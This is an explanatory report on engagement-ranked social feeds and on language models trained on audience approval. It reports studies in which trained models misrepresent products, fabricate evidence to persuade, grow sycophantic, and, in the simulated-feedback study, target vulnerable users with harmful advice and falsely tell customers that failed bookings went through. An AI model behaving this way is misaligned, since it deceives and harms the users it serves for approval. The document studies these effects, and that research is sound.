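Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell during 2017. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, announced that Facebook would respond by predicting which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and showing those posts higher up. He warned that publishers and businesses would probably reach fewer people, and that pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments could lose the most reach.

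Company staff measured success with a points system called "meaningful social interactions". Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports the point values for the first half of 2018, citing an internal note.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without any text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

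A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, so a short insult could qualify. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger was therefore worth 9 points instead of 30. In the formula S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, the change raised the weights on predicted comments and shares relative to the weight on likes.

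Facebook chose these values in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. It also looked at experiments in which some people's posts got extra likes or comments, to estimate how much each kind of feedback encouraged people to post again. Many respondents placed little value on having their posts reshared, but a reshare with a few words attached still earned the full 30 points.

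These are sensible ways to find out what a friend's comment on a dog photo means to the person who posted it, but not whether a reader wants to see a news story with a thousand comments. Facebook used weights from personal exchanges to rank journalism and party politics, which makes this a fairly close real-world case of transfer. The models that predicted comments and shares had presumably learned from political posts too, so it isn't a pure case of transfer. Facebook also published no comparison of how well the new ranking matched people's wishes on each subject.

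### What publishers and parties reported

Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe the effects in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, based on internal documents they reviewed for *The Wall Street Journal*. The change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. But when the company surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt their feeds had got worse.

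Traffic fell by 13% at the online publisher BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News and 46% at Breitbart, a right-wing news site, in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. Facebook had said it would show less from publishers, so some losses were expected, and these figures include no comparison with unaffected publishers. Breitbart's large loss also doesn't fit a simple explanation in which the most partisan outlets gained traffic.

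In the autumn of 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed Facebook to complain about which of BuzzFeed's posts still did well. He cited "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Facebook's points system counted those arguments as meaningful interaction. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform", while videos about the news and articles about animals did poorly.

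Peretti had a commercial interest in getting the ranking changed, but Facebook's own researchers found something similar. According to Metz, an internal memo from that November reported that BuzzFeed links got more clicks when the comments on the post were more negative, and the same was true across 13 other popular publishers and sites.

Political parties also complained. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported what one Polish party's social media team had told them. The team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new ranking. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook. These claims come from people who may have preferred to blame Facebook for their own choices, and neither the newspaper nor the broadcaster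 that reported them names the parties.

The meaning of a reaction can also depend on the subject and the country. In December 2019, a Facebook employee warned in a note that people in Myanmar took a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult. All the reaction emojis had the same weight at the time, so mockery of a sad story earned as many points as laughter at a joke.

### Separate weights for politics

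Facebook's first fix for civic posts concerned a scoring term called "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions). The term raised a post's score for one viewer if other people were likely to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. It therefore had little to do with the viewer's own preferences, and a post could rank highly in someone's feed because it was likely to start an argument among strangers.

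In early tests, weakening this term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed a wider cut to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. According to her memo, he was open to testing it but would not launch it if it meant "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". That autumn the company planned a smaller change, which would reduce the weight of an "angry" reaction to zero for posts on every subject.

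The next repair went further and gave political posts their own weights. Stepanov and Gupta (2021), in *Political Content in Feeds*, announced tests in February 2021 after users complained about seeing too much politics, although political content made up only about 3% of what Americans saw. At first Facebook showed less of it to a small share of users in four countries. In August the company began to put less weight on how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post, and more on how likely they were to give negative feedback. In the formula, w for a predicted comment now depended on the post's subject, and the sum included a larger term for predicted dislike.

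Meta, formerly Facebook, applied the lower weights worldwide in July 2022. It reported that people in the tests saw less content they did not find valuable. In April 2023 it said it was giving more weight to predictions of what people would describe in a survey as informative, meaningful or worth their time. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, had told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects like politics, the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits.

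Meta concluded that comments and shares were a poorer guide to the value of political posts than its general scoring rule implied. This is useful evidence about transfer because Meta had strong commercial reasons to favor engagement. But it gave no figures for how much people's ratings improved, and some of the improvement may have come from showing fewer political posts rather than better-chosen ones.

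Meta reversed course in January 2025. On its policy page, *Our Approach to Political Content*, Meta says that after testing various approaches it will treat political content "more like other types of content" and may recommend political posts from accounts that people do not follow. When Facebook introduced a user control for political content in September 2024, people could change the default to see more politics, but by May 2025 they had to change it to see less.

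Meta last updated the policy page in September 2025, and it still appears to be the company's position in late 2026. The company uses what it calls direct and indirect signals for all subjects but has not published their weights, so outsiders can't tell whether a predicted comment on a political post again counts as much as one on a holiday photograph. *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, a commentary on the January announcement, called the ranking changes the least clear and probably most consequential part.

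### Which politicians and news sources did Twitter amplify?

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on a chronological timeline. This gave it a large comparison group that had never had a ranked feed, which Facebook's critics lacked. The group included nearly two million daily active accounts. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) compared it with a sample of 4% of the remaining users. Most of the researchers were current or former Twitter employees.

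They measured the share of each group that saw at least one tweet from a given set. An amplification of 0% means the tweets reached the same share of both groups. At 100%, they reached twice as large a share of the group with ranked timelines as of the other group.

The political part of the study covered 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, from April to August 2020. Ranking amplified every major party. In six of the countries, it amplified the largest mainstream party on the right significantly more than its rival on the left. The difference in Germany was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the United Kingdom, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Ranking generally amplified parties on the far left and far right less than moderate ones.

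However, individual politicians on the right did not gain significantly more than those on the left. Party and individual results can differ because a party's reach counts each reader once. Suppose two parties each have two politicians. On chronological timelines, each politician reaches 100 people, with no overlap, so each party reaches 200. On ranked timelines, each politician reaches 200 people, an amplification of 100%. If one party's politicians both reach the same 200 people, that party's amplification is 0%. If the other party's politicians reach different people, that party reaches 400, and its amplification is 100%.

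The effects were much smaller for American news. Huszár and colleagues studied about 100 million tweets that linked to news articles, excluding subjects like recipes and sport. Under one set of media bias ratings, ranking amplified left-wing sources by 12%, right-wing sources slightly more, and centrist sources least. Under a second set, left-wing sources gained 10.5% and most of the other differences were small. The choice of ratings therefore affects how strongly the news results support the claim that ranking favours the right.

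Because these figures measure only exposure, the study can't show whether ranking amplified a party's tweets because people wanted to see them or because the tweets provoked people. The study probably also understates the effect of ranking, since people with chronological timelines still saw tweets that accounts they followed had found on ranked timelines and retweeted.

### Did the feeds change people's opinions?

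Experiments on readers test whether a ranking changes people's minds, which is a separate question from whether preference models transfer. A ranking could get people's preferences wrong and change nobody's mind, or change minds while showing people exactly what they want. The experiments still help show how much it matters when a platform uses one scoring rule for everything.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta during the 2020 US election. For three months, the researchers replaced the ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds of randomly chosen volunteers with chronological ones. These volunteers spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they also saw about 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content. The switch did not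 significantly change how polarised they were on the issues, how they felt about the other party, or how much they knew about politics.

Related experiments found similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that reducing posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users had no measurable effect on eight attitudes. In another experiment, summarised in CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, researchers removed most reshared posts for three months. People saw much less political news and knew less about the news, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. A newer study, reported in AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), reduced content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users, without a measurable effect on attitudes.

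An experiment on X found that ranking can change opinions. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited American users in the summer of 2023 and paid them to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the study, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the ranking on as well as off. The table gives both effects in standard deviations.

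| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and feelings about the parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

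The first five effects of switching the ranking on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a bell curve to about the 55th percentile. Of the people switched to the ranked feed, 25% called the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

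Gauthier and colleagues also recorded what the two feeds contained. Ranking made conservative posts about 20% more common and liberal posts 3% more common. Posts from political activists became 27% more common, and posts from news organisations became 58% less common. Twitter's ranking had slightly amplified links to news in 2020, so its effect on news may have reversed by 2023, although the two studies counted different things.

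### Why the two experiments need not conflict

Guess and colleagues only switched ranking off, for people who had mostly had ranked feeds for years. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on political attitudes when they switched ranking off on X. The two studies disagree only if switching ranking on and switching it off must have equal and opposite effects.

On X, switching off engagement ranking clearly didn't undo its effect on overall views. A full reversal should have moved them by about −0.12. The estimated change was +0.02, and its P value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.03 to +0.06.

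One likely reason is that people keep following the accounts a ranking introduced them to after the ranking is switched off. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. If those who switched had gone back to a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 60% higher in their feeds than in the feeds of those who stayed.

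Another possibility is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who keep the default. Those who chose it were slightly older and more often had degrees. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for such differences, but could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as wanting control over one's feed.

Both experiments also found no change in feelings about the parties, which may be harder to shift than opinions about a current court case. The experiments studied different companies, three years apart, under owners with different aims, so the X result might not hold on Facebook even for someone who had never seen a ranked feed.

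A chronological feed is also a poor proxy for a better ranking. On Facebook, it made feeds more civil but less trustworthy, and those changes could have had opposite effects on attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) instead tested five rankings designed to reduce hostility or inform people, such as one that favoured posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. For up to six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension rearranged the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people in a sample of 9,386.

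On average, the new rankings reduced hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That is small, but it equals about two and a half years of growth in the United States, where the gap has widened by an average of 0.6 points a year over the past few decades. Time spent on X rose by about a third of a minute a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by similar amounts. The extension could not change what people saw in phone apps, so the effect might have been larger if the rankings had covered people's whole experience of social media.

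### When politicians write for the ranking

All of these experiments changed what some readers saw, while publishers and parties kept posting for everyone else. In a commentary titled *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that the experiments therefore miss a second effect. On this account, people who post learn which messages a ranking spreads, and over time the supply of messages changes for everyone, including people who have never used a ranked feed.

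Suppose parties would make half their posts negative without engagement ranking, and make 80% negative with it. Ranking also slightly favors negative posts, so they make up 85% of the party posts in a ranked feed and 80% in a chronological one. An experiment that moves a few thousand readers from one feed to the other would find a difference of 5 percentage points. The full effect of ranking is 35 points, but the experiment misses the 30 that come from parties changing what they post, because that change affects both feeds. Running the experiment for longer or on more readers would not fix this, unless so many people switched feeds that parties changed their posts in response.

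*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* makes the same point about the experiments by Guess and colleagues. Stray and colleagues likewise expect their rankings to reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them, partly because creators would then have a reason to post differently. This is a prediction, because their experiment could not change creators' incentives.

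Spillovers can also occur without any change in what people post. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, models a loop in which reactions to an item affect its visibility, which in turn affects later reactions. In the model, giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation. Readers in an experiment's chronological group can still receive posts that spread this way if accounts they follow share them.

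The most direct evidence that producers respond to engagement ranking is the testimony in Facebook's documents, especially the Polish party's estimate. The party specified the size of the change and its cause, and Facebook received similar complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India. BuzzFeed, a business rather than a party, described the same pressure. Still, nobody seems to have checked the Polish estimate against the party's posts.

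Broader measurements are hard to interpret. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk company, found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages on Facebook rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. Facebook's new ranking began during that period, but so did a constitutional crisis that would have made people angry anyway. Parties could also learn from share counts that attacks get shared, even on a platform without ranking.

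For a convincing test, a company could lower the weight on comments for everyone in some countries a year before others, and researchers could compare how parties' posts changed in each. Meta tried its political weights in some countries before extending them worldwide in 2022, though it described the early stages as tests and some covered only a small share of users. No published study seems to have used that staggered rollout to measure what parties posted.

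If producers do adapt, the platform's training data changes too. A model trained in 2017 on people's reactions to a mix of policy posts and attacks would, by 2019, be learning from a feed with fewer policy posts, so it would have less evidence about who might have wanted them.

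## What happens when language models are trained to win sales, votes or approval?

The Polish party had a little over a year to adapt its posts to Facebook's new ranking. A developer can adapt a language model to an audience in an hour or two by having it write many messages and training it on the ones the audience chooses. Such a model writes messages instead of scoring options, but it still has to learn what people prefer, so the question of transfer applies to it too. What it learns from customers may affect what it writes for voters.

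### Simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the sales task, the model wrote a pitch for an electronics product based on its Amazon description. In the election task, it wrote a short speech based on the biography of a candidate for the US Congress. In the social media task, it wrote a post about a news article. In every task, the model had instructions to stay faithful to the source.

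The audience consisted of 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, all played by GPT-4o mini. Each character read two messages, wrote down some thoughts about them, and chose a product, a candidate or a post. El and Zou used these responses in two ways:

- Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate whichever message most of the audience chose, and discards the other.
- Text feedback does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the two messages.

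They then tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles and had GPT-4o check the messages for problems. Misrepresentation meant claims likely to count as unfair or deceptive in commerce. Disinformation meant any number or statistic that was not in the source, and populism meant charged phrases such as "take back".

The gain in the table is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points. A gain of 5.9 means the audience chose the trained model's message 55.9% of the time.

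| Model | Gain in sales | Misrepresentation | Gain in votes | Disinformation in speeches | Populism in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | | 0.9% | | 5.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | 1.4% | 2.4 | 7.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 0.5 | 1.3% | 3.0 | 7.2% | 29.9% |
| Llama, untrained | | 2.3% | | 5.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.4% | 4.2 | 6.4% | 24.5% |
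| Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 2.6% | 4.9 | 6.4% | 25.0% |

One trained model wrote a sales pitch that described a watch case as soft silicone, a material the product description didn't mention. In one campaign speech, the untrained model called the candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions of the model described the candidate as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault" on it.

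The social media results depended heavily on the model. With text feedback, Qwen gained 7.5 points, and the share of its posts containing an unsupported number rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama gained 2.4 points while its share of such posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, so a model can win over an audience without using more unsupported numbers. In the sales task, Qwen's misrepresentation rose even though it won almost no extra customers.

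El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches written before and after text feedback, and preferred the later version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), which is close to the simulated result. El and Zou did not run a similar test with voters.

### How steady are these results?

El and Zou repeated GPT-4o's checks three times. Qwen's rate of populism rose consistently, from between 26.5% and 27.0% before training to between 29.2% and 31.4% after rejection fine-tuning. The sales results were less consistent. Text feedback raised misrepresentation in Llama's pitches by 14%, but that is only about three more pitches per thousand, and in two of the three checks the rate was identical before and after training.

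The paper's abstract pairs this 14% rise in misrepresentation with a 6.3-point gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The abstract's election figures also combine results from two models, with the gain in votes coming from Llama and the increases in disinformation and populism from Qwen.

Repeating the checks measures only how consistently GPT-4o judges the messages. El and Zou appear to have trained each combination of model, task, method and audience once, so we don't know how much the results would change if they repeated the training. The messages themselves may vary a good deal. In two sets of experiments with different audiences, 23.0% and 20.9% of the untrained Llama's speeches were populist, even though neither audience had influenced it yet. That 2.1-point gap is larger than the increase from training in the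 first set.

The people in the second audience were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The table shows the average change from the untrained models.

| Problem | Audience with biographies | Audience with demographic facts |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29% | +18% |
| Populism in elections | +10% | +19% |
| Disinformation in elections | +25% | 0% |
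| Disinformation on social media | +71% | +9% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | +22% | −6% |

Misrepresentation and populism increased with both models, both methods and both audiences, so those effects are probably real, though small. The increase in election disinformation depended on the audience.

The check for disinformation is also narrow. It counts a correct statistic as disinformation if the model added it from memory, but misses an invented endorsement that contains no numbers. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), models trained only to maximise their own gains in bargaining became more deceptive. They made offers bad enough that the other side should have walked away, but their language stayed bland, so a check for suspicious phrases could easily miss this.

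### The missing experiment

El and Zou's study shows that training on an audience's choices can have similar side effects in sales and elections. Because they trained a separate model for each task, the study doesn't show that anything a model learns from sales transfers to elections.

To test that, researchers could have the model trained on sales write speeches for the 1,024 candidates without further training, then compare it with the untrained model and with one trained on elections. If the election model won 55% of votes against the untrained model and the sales model won 53%, three fifths of the gain over 50% would have carried over. Researchers could also check whether the sales model invented more facts about candidates in the same speeches, since that habit could carry over even if the skill of winning votes did not.

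The experiment would need a control model trained on sales pitches picked at random. Training on any pitches might make a model's speeches livelier, and the control would show how much of the effect came from customers' choices. The experiment would also need real voters, because GPT-4o mini played both the customers and the voters. A model that had learned which pitches GPT-4o mini tends to choose might also win its votes without having learned anything about people.

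Testing this should be inexpensive, since each training run took one to two hours on a single graphics processor. The result would also matter for existing safeguards. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks. If sales training makes a model better at winning votes or more likely to mislead voters, blocking election data will not prevent that.

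### From the courtroom to the property market

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published experiment, though it tested transfer in the opposite direction. They trained Qwen models to act as prosecutors in 1,121 historical trials from London's Old Bailey, then tested them on selling houses and giving nutrition advice.

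Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. The model argued with a simulated juror for three rounds and was rewarded almost entirely for increasing the juror's stated probability of convicting. A claim with no basis in the evidence counted as a fabrication, which is a broader and more useful measure than counting unsupported numbers.

The smaller model raised a stubborn juror's probability from 10% by 49 points before training and by 86 points afterwards. Its fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. Although the training had involved no buyers or patients, both models also fabricated substantially more in the house sales and nutrition advice, and the larger model's count more than doubled.

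This is good evidence that a side effect of training on one kind of persuasion can spread to another. It makes the same spread from sales to elections more plausible, but the reverse direction could differ, as it did for some of the reward models tested on each other's datasets. The evidence also concerns the tactics a model uses, and a model could fabricate as often in both domains while being wrong about what persuades people in one of them.

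The tactics may have spread partly because the reward did not distinguish honest from dishonest persuasion. False claims and pressure on the juror were among the tactics most strongly associated with success, but so were logical arguments. Wei and colleagues found that training the model to recognise its own fabrications made it almost perfect at spotting them but hardly changed how it argued. Penalising dishonest tactics during training cut their number by more than half, but the model's persuasiveness then improved much less.

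### When ChatGPT became too agreeable

The best-known case involving real users is an update to GPT-4o, the model then running in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them too much. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

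OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. According to the company, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the weights it gives these signals, but changing them can reverse a ranking, as in the earlier example of two posts on X. An honest answer can score higher than a flattering one on the main signal but lower in total once predicted thumbs ratings are added, even though nobody decided that flattery was desirable.

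OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the problem. Users in a small trial liked the new model, as one would expect if its fault was giving people answers they liked. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

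OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including new uses of memory, and the company did not report the effect of removing only the thumbs signal. OpenAI also didn't mention political questions, but it did say that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A rating system that worked well enough for everyday requests was therefore also shaping answers with more at stake.

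### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced a more extreme version of this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users, treating the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then repeated the process with new conversations.

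One of their four settings consisted of political questions from liberal, conservative, socialist and alt-right users. In one example, a user worries that screens are replacing handwriting and mental arithmetic in schools, and asks whether the model agrees. The model already tended to agree with users before training, and it learned to agree more strongly, even with the most extreme views.

The researchers designed these users to reward agreement, so we can't infer from the result how many real people would. But even a small share might be enough to affect a model's behaviour. Acting as a therapist, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour even when only 2% of users rewarded it for that. It identified those users from their descriptions and mostly gave everyone else sound advice.

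Williams and colleagues also tested each trained model in the other settings and found that harmful behaviour sometimes carried over. A model trained to advise people on risky choices, such as whether to try gambling, also began lying to customers about whether their bookings had gone through. Here the harmful behaviour transferred from personal advice to a consumer service, neither of which is political.

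Standard sycophancy tests barely detected the changes. Filtering the training data helped in some settings but not in others. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the data, the booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but learned to talk people out of booking instead.

### Does ordinary preference training change political answers?

Training for everyday approval might also push a model towards one side of a political question, regardless of who is asking. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Value Drifts* by testing Llama and Qwen models throughout their training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 subjects, including abortion and immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

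The largest changes came from the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Training one Llama model on conversations with an older version of ChatGPT raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training it on a different set of examples, written to teach general tasks, made its answers more supportive.

Preference training came next, using two popular datasets of comparisons between chatbot answers. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it changed the models' positions little or not at all. On abortion, three training methods raised support by 5 to 11 points. But two of the methods raised support on climate change by 20 and 27 points, so the conclusion is a little too strong for subjects other than abortion.

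The researchers attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar positions and differed in style. Movva and colleagues also found this pattern. When Bhatia and colleagues built comparisons between answers that took opposite sides, one method changed the models' positions substantially, but another, which penalises departures from the earlier model, left them almost unchanged.

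This comes fairly close to a test of transfer, because most of the comparisons concerned everyday requests and the test questions were political. But the study didn't check whether the models' answers matched the raters' own views. It also used standalone questions, which could miss sycophancy altogether, because a model that agrees with both liberals and conservatives might look balanced when it hasn't been told the user's politics.

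### Agreeing with whoever is asking

Models adjust their answers to the person they are addressing. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites an experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel in which models showed less liberal bias when the prompt identified the user as conservative. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports a similar pattern for moral questions. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became more agreeable or avoided taking a position when they replied to the person concerned instead of assessing the same actions and opinions independently.

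Many researchers have blamed preference training for this. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this by testing three open models after each stage of training. In one test, users described themselves and their beliefs, then asked the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language research. The table shows how often the model sided with the user, where 50% would be neutral.

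| Model | Before either stage | After example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

All three models sided with users well over half the time before any preference training. Preference training made a large difference only for Tülu 3, mostly on philosophy. OLMo 3's biggest increase came after preference training, when it was trained on problems whose answers a computer can check, which didn't involve anyone's approval.

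Another test included Reddit posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly, chosen because other users had said yes. It measured whether the model validated people's feelings, avoided direct advice or accepted their assumptions, so it covers tone as well as moral judgment. Preference training lowered the sycophancy score slightly for two models and raised it by 4 points for OLMo 3. Across the study's three tests, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

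These results make it unlikely that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in these models. People's preferences may still have contributed, because larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, and the preferred answers in the comparisons tended to be more sycophantic than the rejected ones. The results are also compatible with OpenAI's account, since users' ratings of their own conversations may reward agreement more than these three developers' datasets do.

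Training directly on political answers has a much clearer effect. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, and varied the share of training examples for each side. When the models answered directly, they favoured the side with more examples more heavily than the training data did. They also moved towards that side on questions outside the training data, though by less.

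Some of these models were then used to teach smaller ones, which picked up the same leanings even when the teaching material contained no explicit opinion questions. A developer who removes every political question from the data may therefore still pass on a political preference.

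## How can a preference model be tested and limited before civic use?

Anyone who wants to use a preference model for a civic purpose has to test it on that purpose. Suppose a town of 40,000 people asks for ideas on how to spend €1 million and receives 300. Its staff have time to work out the costs of only 30. A company offers the town a preference model trained on what people in the region buy and watch. Given descriptions of two options, the model predicts which one a person would choose, and it correctly predicted 80% of the purchases held back for testing. The company suggests using it to find the 30 ideas that residents would like most.

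### Which decision, and whose preferences?

The town should start by writing down what the model would decide. Choosing 30 of the 300 ideas for costing rules out the other 270, even though it may seem like office work. The town also has to say whose preferences count. The company's data covers its customers, but the town may also want to include people who shop elsewhere, teenagers, or commuters who use its streets every day.

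The wording of the question matters too. Someone without children might choose a swimming pool if asked which idea they would use, and a playground if asked which one the town should pay for. In the self-driving car surveys, what people would buy similarly differed from what they thought was moral. The town should choose the wording before it sees any results, so that nobody can pick the version that makes the model look most accurate.

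It then needs fresh judgments from a random sample of those people. The company's customers would be easier to reach, but the model may predict their judgments unusually well. Old survey answers are also risky because a language model may have been trained on them.

### Is 58% accuracy good enough?

Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen residents each compare two randomly chosen ideas, and the model correctly predicts 58% of their choices. That looks mildly useful next to the 50% expected from guessing. A tougher comparison is with a simple model that uses only each resident's age, sex, neighbourhood and type of housing, and is trained on the answers of a separate group of residents. Suppose this baseline correctly predicts 56%.

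| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model right | 420 | 160 | 580 |
| Preference model wrong | 140 | 280 | 420 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

The 95% confidence interval for the preference model's accuracy runs from 55% to 61%. Its advantage over the baseline depends only on the 300 choices that one of them got right and the other got wrong. The model got 160 of these right and the baseline got 140, which gives the model an advantage of 2 percentage points. The interval for that advantage runs from −1.4 to 5.4, so the consumer data may have added nothing.

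The town's decision depends on how large an advantage it needs, which it should have set in advance. If it required at least 10 points to justify the cost and the risk of mistakes, it can reject the model now, because the top of the interval is far below 10. If 3 points would have been enough, the result is inconclusive. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 2 points would need about 5,900 residents, and the town might reasonably decide that so small an advantage isn't worth finding.

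Asking each resident about ten pairs would be cheaper than finding ten times as many residents, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The town would therefore have to calculate the interval by resampling people rather than answers, or the interval would be too narrow.

If the company objects that residents' answers are too erratic for any model to predict, the town can check by asking some residents the same question again two weeks later. If 80% give the same answer, and residents are equally likely to depart from their usual answer on every pair, a model that always predicted the usual answer would be right about 89% of the time. Erratic answers would then explain only a small part of the drop from 80% to 58%.

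The company could also point out that the baseline was trained on local answers and its own model wasn't. The town could test whether the consumer data contains anything useful by adding the model's predictions to the baseline and checking whether accuracy improves, much as Hersh asked what shopping data added to a voter file. But the town already has the local answers, so it has no reason to choose a model that doesn't use them and could train a new one on them instead.

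### Agreement or similar wording?

A model trained on civic choices can still learn the wrong thing from them. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) checked for this with political opinions, much as the Deep Value Benchmark did with AI assistants.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts with similar embeddings usually have similar meanings. An online consultation could use embeddings to guess which statements a participant would agree with from something they wrote. But texts with similar embeddings can express opposing views. In one example, a participant writes that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A standard embedding model gave this a similarity of 0.87 to a statement of the opposite view in almost the same words, and 0.82 to a statement of the same argument in different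 words.

Blair and colleagues split the difference between two such similarities into two parts:

similarity to the preferred statement − similarity to the other statement = Δₛ + Δₜ

Δₛ is the part due to stance and values, and Δₜ is the part due to wording and style. In the example, the total is −0.05. If stance contributes +0.10, wording must contribute −0.15, and halving the weight on wording would make the total positive. In ordinary data, people who share an opinion often share vocabulary, so a model that relies on wording can do well until opinion and wording conflict.

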